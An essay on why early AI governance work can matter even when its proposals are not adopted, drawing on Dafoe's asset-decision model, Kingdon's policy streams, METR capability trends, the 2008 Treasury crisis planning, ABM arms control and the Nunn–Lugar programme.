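# The indirect value of early AI policy work: expertise, credibility and constraint before rapid change

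## What early policy work can leave behind

Early policy work is the research, drafting, advising, advocacy and institution-building that people do before the technology or danger it concerns has fully arrived. Examples include health officials writing plans between pandemics and lawyers drafting rules for machines that nobody has built yet. Much of the early policy work on artificial intelligence belongs to a young field called AI governance. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes the field as concerned with how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems.

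A policy proposal written years ahead will probably not fit the situation in which a government needs one. Its drafters have to guess what the technology will be able to do, which companies or states will control it, and what legislators will accept by then. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, calls such features of the world strategic parameters, because they determine which interventions are appropriate or viable. A proposal assumes a value for each of them, and one bad guess can make the whole text useless, however well written. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the underlying problem nearsightedness, meaning that people see the shape of distant problems poorly. Dafoe predicts that any attempt to write a plan for the international control of AI many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail".

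People usually justify writing an early policy proposal by its direct and indirect value. Direct value is the good the proposal does if a government or company adopts it and it works as intended. Indirect value is the good done by what the work leaves behind, whatever happens to the proposal.

Suppose a small team spends two years on a bill to license the largest AI models, and the legislature votes it down. The bill has no direct value, but a legislative aide now understands how companies train such models, an official in the ministry knows whom to call with a technical question, and the next drafter can borrow a definition from the bill. Each of these is an asset, meaning anything left by early work that can improve a later decision. The companies that fought the bill may also have learned how to organise, and they will still be organised when a better bill is proposed. This is a constraint,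 meaning an effect of early policy that makes a better later policy harder to adopt.

Supporters of any failed proposal can say that it "built capacity", and this is hard to disprove. A claim of indirect value therefore needs a mechanism that connects the work to some later decision, and Dafoe offers one.

### From research to decisions

Allan Dafoe was directing the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when he set out what he calls an asset-decision model of research impact. It starts from the far end. At some point somebody will take a decision that matters: an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general, a diplomat, a head of state. Research is useful if it supplies assets that help that person decide well. Dafoe counts two stages, but a link between them deserves its own place, so the full chain runs like this:

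1. Research and related work produce assets.
2. The assets reach the people who take the decisions.
3. Those people decide better than they otherwise would have.

Early policy work can fail to influence policy at any stage. A research group may learn nothing useful, or it may learn a great deal but know nobody in government. A minister may also hear excellent advice but still do what the party wanted.

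Dafoe's list of assets includes technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, well-motivated and competent advisers, and credibility, authority and connections for those advisers. Only the solutions and insights can easily be written down. The others exist in people's heads or in their relationships, which makes a big difference to how they age, because an adviser can change her mind in response to news while a report she has published stays the same.

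The middle link gets the least attention in most accounts of research impact, but Dafoe stresses it. One lesson he draws from the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945–1946 is that experts need trusted access to those with power. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that while running the centre he informally advised Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind. He later joined the company, now Google DeepMind, because an insider better understands the decisions its leaders face and can advise many more of the people who make them. His account shows that expertise from a research centre reached the people in charge of a leading AI developer, which would not appear in a count of adopted proposals. However, it is his own account of his influence, and it does not show that any particular decision was better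 as a result.

Dafoe then contrasts two ways of valuing research. On the product model, the value lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. This suits applied research on a well-defined problem, such as his example of work on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows in advance what a useful result would look like. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from the growth of a community of competent people. Research brings experts from other disciplines to bear on AI. It makes researchers more competent and gives authority to people with thoughtful views on long-term risk. It widens networks and career paths so that the field can absorb more junior people. It also screens, trains and places them.

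By his estimate, the written product accounts for only about a fifth of what AI governance research is worth, and the other assets make up the remaining 80% or so. For technical research on AI safety, he attributes a larger share of the value to the product, though still less than half.

The 80% figure is one practitioner's judgement, and Dafoe presents it only as that. He describes no data, no method and no unit for adding up "value". He was also judging his own enterprise. Lawfare's *Allan Dafoe*, a short biography from his Oxford years, lists "building the field of AI governance" as part of his research focus. Dafoe points out that researchers have a motive to exaggerate the importance of the product, since funders like a concrete story about what their money will buy, but the director of a centre that trains researchers has a motive to play it down. The hypothesis that a tally of adopted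 proposals misses much of what this work achieves is still plausible, but the figure itself is too poorly supported to use in a calculation.

Dafoe does not treat the 80% share as fixed. In a footnote he acknowledges that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer, more urgent and more in need of a written solution. His extreme example is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, where the wording plainly matters, though even there he expects the drafters' tacit knowledge to play a critical part. By that reasoning, the 80% applies to a field at an early stage and should fall wherever governments have begun to ask for legal text.

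Dafoe thinks good research products may still be the best way to build the other assets, which he calls ironic. He compares this with public funding of basic science, where agencies award grants mainly on the merits of the research, but governments justify the spending by its by-products, such as a national stock of expertise, networks of talent and spin-off businesses. AI policy research has similar by-products, because people learn a subject by trying hard to get a particular answer right, and officials have reason to trust an analyst whose last paper held up. A programme that pursued prestige and connections at the expense of research would probably produce advisers with access to officials but little useful advice.

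### Policy windows

Dafoe's model does not specify when the decision will come. To explain timing, political scientists often turn to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon studied the US federal government and, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book, drew on 247 interviews conducted from 1976 to 1979.

Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate processes, or "streams" (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). He rejected the idea of a tidy sequence in which a policymaker notices a problem, officials work out the options and the policymaker picks the best.

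- In the problem stream, attention lurches from issue to issue, sometimes after a disaster and often for reasons unrelated to how serious the issue is.
- In the policy stream, researchers, officials, congressional staff and interest groups propose solutions and rework each other's ideas, usually slowly.
- In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and organised pressure change what those in power are willing to do.

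Large changes become possible when the streams meet. This short period is called a policy window, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

Early work matters because attention shifts quickly and a workable proposal takes far longer to develop, so when officials want a solution there is seldom time to start from nothing. Before a proposal is ready, it has usually gone through what Kingdon called softening. Specialists ask whether it would work, whether it fits the values of their community, what it would cost, and whether the public and elected politicians would accept it, and they trim it accordingly. Advocates, the most effective of whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then wait for a problem that suits the proposal. Having a proposal ready can even help keep the policy window open, because attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

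Kingdon's account is compatible with Dafoe's expectation that solutions written long in advance will fail. Kingdon's advocates succeed because they have a solution ready, but they have revised it in response to criticism, perhaps many times. This process produces both a text and a group of people who know its weak points and can change it quickly. A draft left untouched for six years has no such group to revise it.

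Later work on Kingdon's framework strengthens the case that people matter more than texts. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reports a revision by Øvald (2024) in which the first window produces only a commitment to act. Different actors then bargain over the details. If that is right, advocates whose contribution ends with the original paper will miss the stage at which politicians settle what the policy will contain. Signé also reports Birkland's finding that a crisis doesn't always open a window. Whether it does depends partly on how clear the causes and harms are and on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise, and early work can supply such groups.

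Early policy work can supply prepared proposals to every side. Signé cites a study by Khanal and colleagues that calls the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs", able to influence the framing of problems, the supply of solutions and the politics all at once. A small research group that has made policymakers familiar with its proposal may find that a company with far more staff has prepared one too. Existing law can also be an obstacle. Howlett and colleagues, also in Signé's review, add a stream for the policy instruments already in place, which can enable or limit new policy.

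The framework's concepts are loose enough to fit almost any case after the event. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 meaningful applications in at least 65 countries between 2000 and 2014, but they ask whether anyone can identify the causal effect of its main elements. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially. The framework gives a good reason to think that preparation helps, but no way to tell in advance when a window will open or how much difference a particular group's preparation would make.

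### The pace of AI progress

How long a proposal stays useful depends on how fast its subject changes, and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has been changing very fast. One common measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step jobs by itself) will succeed half the time.

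In January 2026, METR (2026) wrote that its original data showed the horizon, meaning the length of tasks that models can finish, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements for METR that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the technology news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports their result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

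If a bill takes two years from first draft to final vote, and the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, the systems in use at the vote could handle tasks about eleven times as long as those available when drafting began. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks could be about a hundred times as long. A rule written for a program that answers one question at a time covers little of what an agent might do in a week of unsupervised work.

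These horizons describe performance on test tasks, and they are less certain for long tasks. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do with the messier problems of real research, and the company data it relies on do look more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves, which is far short of a work week. But the figure was 23% in March, so even by this measure the success rate doubled in seven months, less time than many legislatures spend on a single bill.

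AI progress may be speeding up, because AI companies use their models to build the next ones. METR staff worked at Anthropic, another leading developer, from August to October 2026 to find out how much this matters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A legislator who wants to know how fast AI is improving therefore has to decide whom to trust, and a proposal written in 2023 doesn't help with that decision.

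Four kinds of asset might still help that legislator: knowledge gained by planning, trained people with contacts among decision-makers, credibility earned before it was needed, and public institutions that are already operating. Two kinds of constraint might get in the way: rules and plans that stay in place after their assumptions have failed, and the opponents an early campaign made and the goodwill it used up.

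## What planning teaches when the plan is not used

Dafoe expects blueprints written years ahead to fail, but he still thinks people should try to write them. He cites Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Anyone who tries to plan the international control of AI has to anticipate complications and think through possible solutions. Dafoe believes he has learned a great deal about the problem this way, but he finds the lessons hard to put in writing, which makes them hard for others to check.

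Planners in other fields have left better records. The US Treasury spent much of 2007 and 2008 drafting responses to a financial crisis that began with bad mortgages. Phillip Swagel, its assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, described the work in *The Financial Crisis* (2009). He says that whenever academics write that the government should "force" banks to do something, their next sentence should cite the section of the US legal code that allows it. Some academics wanted to force banks to take public money, for instance, but no law allowed this.

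A drafter finds such gaps early because they have to specify who will act, under what power and on what evidence. In late 2007 Treasury officials wanted mortgage companies to ease the terms of a loan whenever this cost less than seizing the house. The companies that collected the payments weren't sure they had the legal right to change loans that belonged to investors. Anyone who held a second mortgage on the same house could block a deal until they were paid off. Under accounting rules, changing too many loans could also bring them back onto the books of the firms that had sold them, unless default was "reasonably foreseeable". Nobody had measured that for these borrowers, so Treasury economists examined individual loan records with staff from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They found that default was foreseeable, and the Treasury sent the results to the regulator responsible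 for the accounting question.

The officials had also misjudged why foreclosures would rise, expecting it to happen when low introductory interest rates ran out, which Swagel concedes was not the main cause. Other agencies reused the work anyway. The FDIC followed a similar procedure after it took over the failed lender IndyMac in July 2008, and the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted much of the FDIC's version that November. In March 2009 the Obama administration launched an interest-rate subsidy for homeowners, which Swagel traces to a Treasury draft of October 2007.

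Swagel is crediting his own department with other people's programmes, and he admits that readers will find his paper defensive. The FDIC might have arrived at the same steps without help, since a lender has only a few ways to lower a monthly payment. Still, his example shows how a procedure can outlast the forecast that prompted it.

### Which knowledge lasts

Most drafts contain both transferable and specific knowledge. Transferable knowledge helps in situations the planner didn't foresee. For example, the steps for working out an affordable mortgage payment were just as useful for borrowers who had fallen behind for reasons the planner hadn't expected. Specific knowledge depends on one forecast and loses its value if that forecast is wrong.

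Legal knowledge goes out of date slowly, judging by the New York Fed's *Doomsday Book*, a collection of model contracts and legal memos that lawyers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a branch of the US central bank, kept for emergencies. The June 2006 edition included memos from the 1970s. Its editor warned colleagues that many of the memos were "still useful" but no longer fully current. Congress had significantly amended the Bankruptcy Code six times between 1984 and 2005, so readers could not rely on the details of any memo that discussed it. But the editor counted only one major structural change to the code since 1978, in its treatment of financial contracts. A lawyer could therefore learn the outline of the law from a twenty-year-old memo and then check the details.

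The book was useful in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns ran short of cash. The New York Fed kept it in business for several days by lending it money through another bank, JPMorgan Chase. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, wrote in his memoir *Stress Test* (2014) that his general counsel had taken the idea from the Doomsday Book. The collection does contain a January 1999 memo on lending through another bank, though Geithner may have meant a different page. To keep the collection usable, the New York Fed had given one person the job of compiling it and another the job of approving every change, and its lawyers said it could never be finished.

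Specific knowledge can go out of date within months. In spring 2008 Treasury officials worked from an estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities, and they planned a rescue fund of $500 billion. In September they asked Congress for $700 billion. By November even $700 billion looked too small for everything they wanted to do.

The same difference applies to drafts about AI. If AI keeps progressing at the pace METR has measured, a capability threshold in a draft bill will become outdated, as the $500 billion figure did. Knowing which ministry has the power to inspect a data centre should stay useful for years, more like knowing the Bankruptcy Code.

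### The "Break the Glass" memo

The $500 billion figure comes from a memo that Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote after Bear Stearns collapsed. They revised it more than a dozen times in March and April 2008, in discussions with Federal Reserve officials in Washington and New York. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson then took both men with him to show it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. They named the plan after a fire alarm behind glass because they meant it only for an emergency. The memo was ten pages long, according to *Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013), a blog post that reproduces a description by the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who later obtained the document.

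Swagel and Kashkari started from the view that banks had too little capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors lose anything. They listed four ways for the government to help:

- buy the banks' bad mortgage assets;
- insure those assets against further losses;
- buy shares in the banks, which adds capital directly;
- refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers default.

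Paulson preferred to buy the bad assets. Dan Jester, David Nason and Jeremiah Norton, who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, give his reasons in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018). He opposed almost anything that people could call nationalisation, and he feared that banks with the government as an owner would struggle to become profitable and private again. He later argued that merely announcing a large buyer would raise the price of the assets and so strengthen every bank that held them.

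The Treasury did not take the plan to Congress that spring. The economy was still growing, and Swagel and his colleagues could not imagine Congress approving such a sum. A refusal might also have set off the panic they wanted to prevent.

In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and panic followed. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for authority to buy $700 billion of "mortgage-related assets". Treasury negotiators and the leaders of both parties then agreed on a longer bill, but the House of Representatives voted it down on 29 September. Congress passed an amended version, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, on 3 October. The Act allowed the Treasury to buy troubled assets, which it defined first as mortgages and securities based on them. A second, much wider definition covered any other financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary, after consulting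 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought it necessary to buy to stabilize the markets.

Bank shares fitted the wider definition. Ten days after the vote, Paulson offered capital to the nine largest American banks under a new $250 billion programme. In November he announced that the Treasury would not use the fund to buy bad assets.

Part of his reason was how much lending each dollar would support. According to Jester and colleagues, a dollar of new capital lets a bank lend another $8 to $12, while a dollar spent on bad assets buys a dollar of assets. Buying assets adds much capital only if the government pays well above their value on the bank's books. Speed also mattered, as the Dow Jones index fell 18% in the week after Congress passed the Act, and buying assets would have been slow. They included more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans,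 and the Treasury planned to price them by auction. Swagel expected the first auction in December, for perhaps a few hundred million dollars, with later ones reaching $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Officials thought they had to spend at least $200 billion on assets to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months at that pace.

The memo's clearest contribution was that Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had already argued about the alternatives, so when they looked for options in September, they found the ones they knew from the spring. It helped less with the practical work. Treasury staff had been preparing share purchases that would match money from private investors, but by October there were hardly any private investors to match, and staff had to write new terms with regulators and outside lawyers in four days. Officials could also have found the idea of buying bank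 shares in many other places. Sweden had done something similar in its banking crisis in the early 1990s, academics were publicly calling for it, and soon after the Act passed, Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* discussed how the Treasury should do it. Without the memo, the Treasury would probably still have bought shares, but perhaps some days later, and that delay would have mattered in October.

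The memo may also have fixed attention on the wrong option. In September Paulson went back to the option he had liked in the spring, and he and Bernanke defended it in public. His staff were still preparing auctions in late October. The Treasury then lost trust by changing course, and Swagel recalls real doubts about whether Congress would release the second half of the money.

But the preference for buying bad assets was older than the memo. Bankers and investors had already been telling the Treasury to buy them, and Paulson disliked state ownership on principle. Swagel also argues that Congress would never have approved a plan to buy bank shares, because House Republicans would have refused and Democrats would not have voted for it alone. If he is right, asking for asset purchases was the only way to get the money. His claim is untested because nobody asked Congress directly for share purchases,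 and he had an interest in defending the order of events.

The two insider accounts also differ on when Paulson changed his mind. Swagel dates this to the days after the Act passed. Jester and colleagues write that Paulson had already told President Bush that share purchases would probably be necessary, and that they themselves had doubted the asset plan and wanted the Act to give the Treasury broad powers. The memo probably reinforced an existing preference. It did less harm than a single-option memo might have, because the people who disagreed with Paulson could point to an alternative he had already considered.

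The memo also shows that foreseeing an objection is easier than answering it. Swagel and Kashkari warned that buying assets would not by itself help homeowners, and that banks might take the money without lending more. Sorkin notes that both problems later caused public outrage. The Treasury had known about them for five months and had no good answer to either.

In a comment printed with Swagel's paper, the economist René Stulz identifies a larger gap. He does not assess the claims about Congress, which he considers outside his expertise, but he blames the Treasury for not acting before Lehman failed. He argues that after Bear Stearns anyone could see that investors might suddenly withdraw their money from an investment bank, yet the government still had no procedure for dealing with a failing one. The memo's four options were ways to strengthen banks, and none would have provided that procedure.

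### International control of nuclear weapons

Swagel and Kashkari wrote roughly five months before the crisis they had in mind, while Dafoe's main historical example involves a gap of more than thirty years. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched how they would affect relations between states. His work helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see that a world with such weapons would need global control to avoid a catastrophic arms race.

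Wells was right about the general problem, and his insight was still useful in 1945, but it gave diplomats little help with the negotiations of 1945–1946. Dafoe lists some of what the outcome depended on: bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, the rules of the new United Nations Security Council, business interest in nuclear energy, and the personalities of Truman, Stalin and a few others. The Security Council did not exist in 1913, so no one writing then could have planned for its voting rules.

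Dafoe considers the Acheson–Lilienthal Report the most serious plan for international control. The 1946 report, written by a group of American officials and advisers, proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic work under an international authority. Dafoe thinks the plan would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. Their expertise turned a general aim into a proposal that governments could negotiate over.

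It did not give them control over what happened next. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, almost stopped the report. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American position at the United Nations, then distorted the plan and argued for it badly. Groves also persuaded American decision-makers that the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time, which gave them less reason to make concessions. His forecast was wrong, but few people could correct it because he controlled the information about the weapons and the world's supplies of nuclear material.

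Dafoe concludes that a field needs experts on many subjects who can adapt what they know to a particular negotiation. The history is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence that expertise changes outcomes, because the attempt failed. Stalin might have rejected the plan even if Groves had supported it and Baruch had presented it well. The example supports the smaller claim that expertise gave the American government a better proposal than it would otherwise have had.

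### From forecasts to strategy

In Washington in 1946 and 2008, the people in charge at least had the experts' work. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the best forecasts of AI progress seldom reach decision-makers. In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), he describes a pipeline with forecasters at one end, advocates at the other, and almost nobody in the middle turning forecasts into decisions about which allies to seek, which proposals to draft and when to push them.

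Leicht supports this with the policy campaigns of 2023, which he thinks missed four developments:

- The growing economic value of AI would make governments lose interest in summits about its safety.
- A close association with one political party would put earlier gains at risk, such as President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration repealed.
- Legal triggers based on the amount of computation used to train a model would become less and less precise, which he believes contributed to the veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.
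- Companies had good reasons to protect their models against misuse, so warnings of harm in the near term would look exaggerated.

He does not quote any forecasts from 2023 that got these things right. The first two concern economic incentives and party politics, which forecasts of AI capabilities don't cover. The campaigners may have lacked a good forecast rather than ignored one. His examples also stop in early 2025. A stricter test would compare what analysts had written before a later AI incident with what officials did in the weeks after it, looking for borrowed options or wording. Treasury records make this comparison possible for 2008. Without something like it, a claim that anyone used or ignored prepared analysis is only an impression.

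Leicht answers two likely objections. Some people in the field told him that organisations do this strategic work in secret. He replies that their campaigns would then have looked different, and that AI safety advocates have been willing to publish other sensitive information. Other policy professionals believe that an hour spent reacting to events is worth ten spent preparing for them. Leicht accepts that this may be true elsewhere, but he thinks AI is unusual for three reasons. The technology can make a proposal obsolete in the time it takes to write it. Politicians have few fixed positions on AI, so a shock can change their views a great deal. Commercial and geopolitical pressure is also so strong that advocates make progress only during short policy windows.

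Leicht proposes that each organisation bet on one trajectory. One that expects AI to cause large job losses should seek out unions, hire people who know labour policy and draft bills that combine AI safety with help for displaced workers. When the job losses come, politicians will listen to it because it cared about the issue before everyone else did. If something else happens first, the organisation may become nearly obsolete, but Leicht considers this a risk worth taking.

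Dafoe thinks AI could develop in several ways. A single system might far exceed human abilities, many specialised systems might interact, or AI might spread through the economy as electricity did. Each brings different dangers, so he wants the field to have a broad range of expertise.

Dafoe is talking about the whole field and Leicht about single organisations, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Leicht relies on funders and competition to get organisations to prepare for different trajectories. Suppose five trajectories are equally likely and five organisations each prepare for one. If they divide the trajectories among themselves, one of them will be ready whatever happens. If each chooses independently and at random, there is a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that nobody has prepared for the one that occurs. If all five follow the same popular forecast, the chance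 is 80%. Leicht warns against strongly correlated decisions, but he only hopes the market for funding will prevent them. AI policy groups that share donors, staff and reading could easily end up preparing for the same trajectory.

An organisation can also commit to a problem without committing to one solution. Swagel and Kashkari prepared for one kind of crisis, in which banks ran out of capital, and wrote down four ways to respond. When the option Paulson preferred proved too slow, the Treasury turned to another. A group that prepares for job losses could likewise work out two or three alternatives to the bill it likes best. If it is wrong about job losses altogether, it will still know how a bill gets through a committee and which agency has the power to act, but it may have to find new allies and rebuild its reputation.

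## How early work trains people and connects them to decision-makers

The officials who wrote the Treasury's 2008 memo already worked for the person who would use it. Most people who do early AI policy work are outside government, in universities, think tanks and nonprofits, so they still have to gain the trusted access that Dafoe stressed.

Early projects can give people access to decision-makers. Suppose a research group gets a grant to study how governments could inspect data centres. It hires six people, only two of whom know much about the subject. Over three years they learn it, brief some committee staff and answer occasional questions from officials. Then one of them takes a job in a ministry. When data centres become an urgent issue, hardly anyone may remember the group's report, but the minister's office asks her what to do, and she phones the former colleagues who know the parts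 she doesn't.

Money speeds up only some of the process of building expertise and connections. A ministry can hire a consultant within a week, but money can't replace the five years in which an official might have learned whether the consultant's answers were reliable. Senior jobs usually go to people who have held junior ones. In Washington, many appointments are made soon after an election, so someone who is ready a year late may have to wait for the next election. Officials also have little time to meet new people during a crisis.

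In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord lists kinds of work that produce results only after some years, including founding a field, completing a PhD, training students and rising to a senior position in government. Over a period of only three years, he thinks other work would usually do more good. When Ord met Dafoe about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments want to hire them or hear from them. Practitioners also help the field grow by training others, which is another reason to start early.

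### Preparing people before choosing a policy

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) applied this reasoning to career advice. Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for more than a year. He thought the field was stuck because its main questions were too vague and tangled for ordinary researchers to answer. It needed what he called disentanglement research, which breaks such questions into clearer ones. Few people could do this, and the only way he knew to identify them was to look for people who had already done it.

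Flynn wanted most work on concrete policy to wait until they made progress. He did not know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual-property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong guess could be hard to reverse, because a group that has just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed.

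He therefore advised most people to build up their skills, stay in touch with the field and look for positions of influence, especially in the US federal government. He thought such positions were worth seeking even if the chance of getting one was low. Clear policy directions might emerge late, leaving "a very narrow window of time" in which many capable people would have to act together. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, another careers guide, similarly advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works and meeting people, since pushing a specific proposal too soon can easily make things worse.

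Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", without a stated reason. Parts of it are clearly outdated, since governments wrote rules for AI without waiting for a settled strategy. The advice also had a weakness from the start, because while cautious people wait, less cautious ones take the jobs and officials get used to asking them. Officials also have no record by which to judge an adviser who has never recommended anything. And it is hard to tell from outside whether someone is waiting for the right moment or has settled into a government career.

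Flynn's own career followed the route he described, at least for a while. According to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, he was the founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and then became a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. He moved from an early research group in Oxford to one much closer to the US government. Older networks can help show whether such moves change what governments do, because historians have had time to study their results.

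### How arms control ideas reached Moscow

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) follows an idea from a small group of American experts to a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists at Harvard, MIT and RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, developed a new theory of arms control. They thought two enemies could keep their nuclear weapons and still agree on limits that would make both less likely to strike first, whereas earlier campaigners had mostly wanted to get rid of weapons.

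Their theory led to the odd conclusion that two rival countries would both be safer if neither built anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. No such system could stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first. A country with this partial defence would therefore have more to gain from attacking first. Its opponent would see this and build more missiles to get through.

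Adler argues that such theories had unusual influence because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Leaders therefore based their expectations on models, which only a few specialists could build. He calls these specialists an epistemic community, a network of experts whom policymakers accept as authorities in their field. Members carried the community's ideas into government themselves. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, for example, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961.

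The ideas reached the Soviet Union partly through private meetings. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American and Soviet scientists had discussed missile defence since the first Pugwash Conference on Science and World Affairs in 1957. In talks in 1964, the Americans argued that ABM systems would fail against a determined opponent and set off a race between missiles and defences, and they proposed a treaty to limit such systems. The senior Soviet scientists involved included the physicist Lev Artsimovich.

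Soviet leaders were slow to accept the argument. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin dismissed it because he saw nothing wrong with a country defending itself. But the two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, eight years after the 1964 talks and fifteen years after the first conference. The treaty allowed each country only two defended sites.

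It is hard to establish how much of the change in Moscow came from the scientists. *Communicators in the Cold War*, a German peace-research report, credits Pugwash and a smaller US–Soviet study group with a "major contribution" to it, and says that the American approach to arms control had previously been quite alien to the Soviets. Historians can document the meetings and the change in the Soviet position, but it is harder to show that Soviet scientists went home and persuaded their government. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a 2022 case study, looked closely at this step and found only weak evidence for it, although its author leans towards thinking the meetings mattered. The study's supervisor points out how hard it is to reconstruct a decision that a secretive government made fifty years ago.

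The Soviet government had other reasons to sign. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, and the Americans had begun to build a system of their own. On the American side, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the treaty's success to supporters who offered something to people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. The strategists' theory would have appealed mainly to those who cared about stability, so it can't explain the whole coalition.

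Adler's history is therefore good evidence that contacts can spread an idea to a rival government, but weaker evidence that the treaty depended on those contacts. Without the meetings, the two sides might still have limited ABM systems, but Soviet negotiators would have had less time to get used to the idea and might have proposed much looser limits.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme

The ABM case took years to produce any results, but in 1991 a network of American experts got results in weeks, largely because its members already knew each other.

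Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest in August 1991 when he heard that hardliners in Moscow had detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn told Russia Matters, a Harvard project, that he thought the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, had sponsored the conference. Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet expert who had become his friend during earlier exchanges between the two countries' legislators, was also there. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

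Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, first tried to take money from the defence budget to help the Soviets. They withdrew the plan after their colleagues refused to send aid abroad during a recession. Nunn later said, in a speech kept in the Clinton White House archive, that this happened in late September. But the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*, written as senators were preparing a replacement, dates the first plan's failure to only the week before. The newspaper's date is probably more accurate because it was reporting at the time, which would mean the effort was revived even faster than Nunn remembered.

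A Harvard study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which Carnegie had paid for, came out between the two attempts. Ashton Carter, a physicist and one of its authors, said that without American technical help the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year, so the job would take seven years. Nunn recalled that the study "had an astounding effect". He formed a partnership with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator with wide influence in his party, and they won over other senators within three or four weeks.

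The study reached Senators Nunn and Lugar easily because Carnegie had already connected the people involved. According to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, Nunn and Lugar belonged to a Carnegie committee of academics, officials and politicians who met regularly to discuss the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and several committee members contributed to the study. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, arranged for Carter to meet the two senators. On 21 November Nunn and Lugar invited a group of colleagues to breakfast, where Carter presented the findings.

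A few days later the Senate voted 86–8 for the new plan. President Bush signed it two weeks later, and the Soviet Union collapsed two weeks after that (NTI, *The Nunn-Lugar Program*, 2012). The law let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million to help transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons (*The Nunn-Lugar program*). Carter and Hamburg went to Russia and Ukraine with the senators the following spring. Some of the Harvard researchers, including Carter, later ran the programme from inside the government, according to the US Department of War's *Carter*.

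The sources disagree about how quickly the researchers worked. The Los Angeles Times called their work a six-month study, which would mean they started before the coup, but the case study says they started after it. Either way, Carter had spent much of the previous decade studying how governments keep control of their nuclear weapons, so he did not have to learn the subject first.

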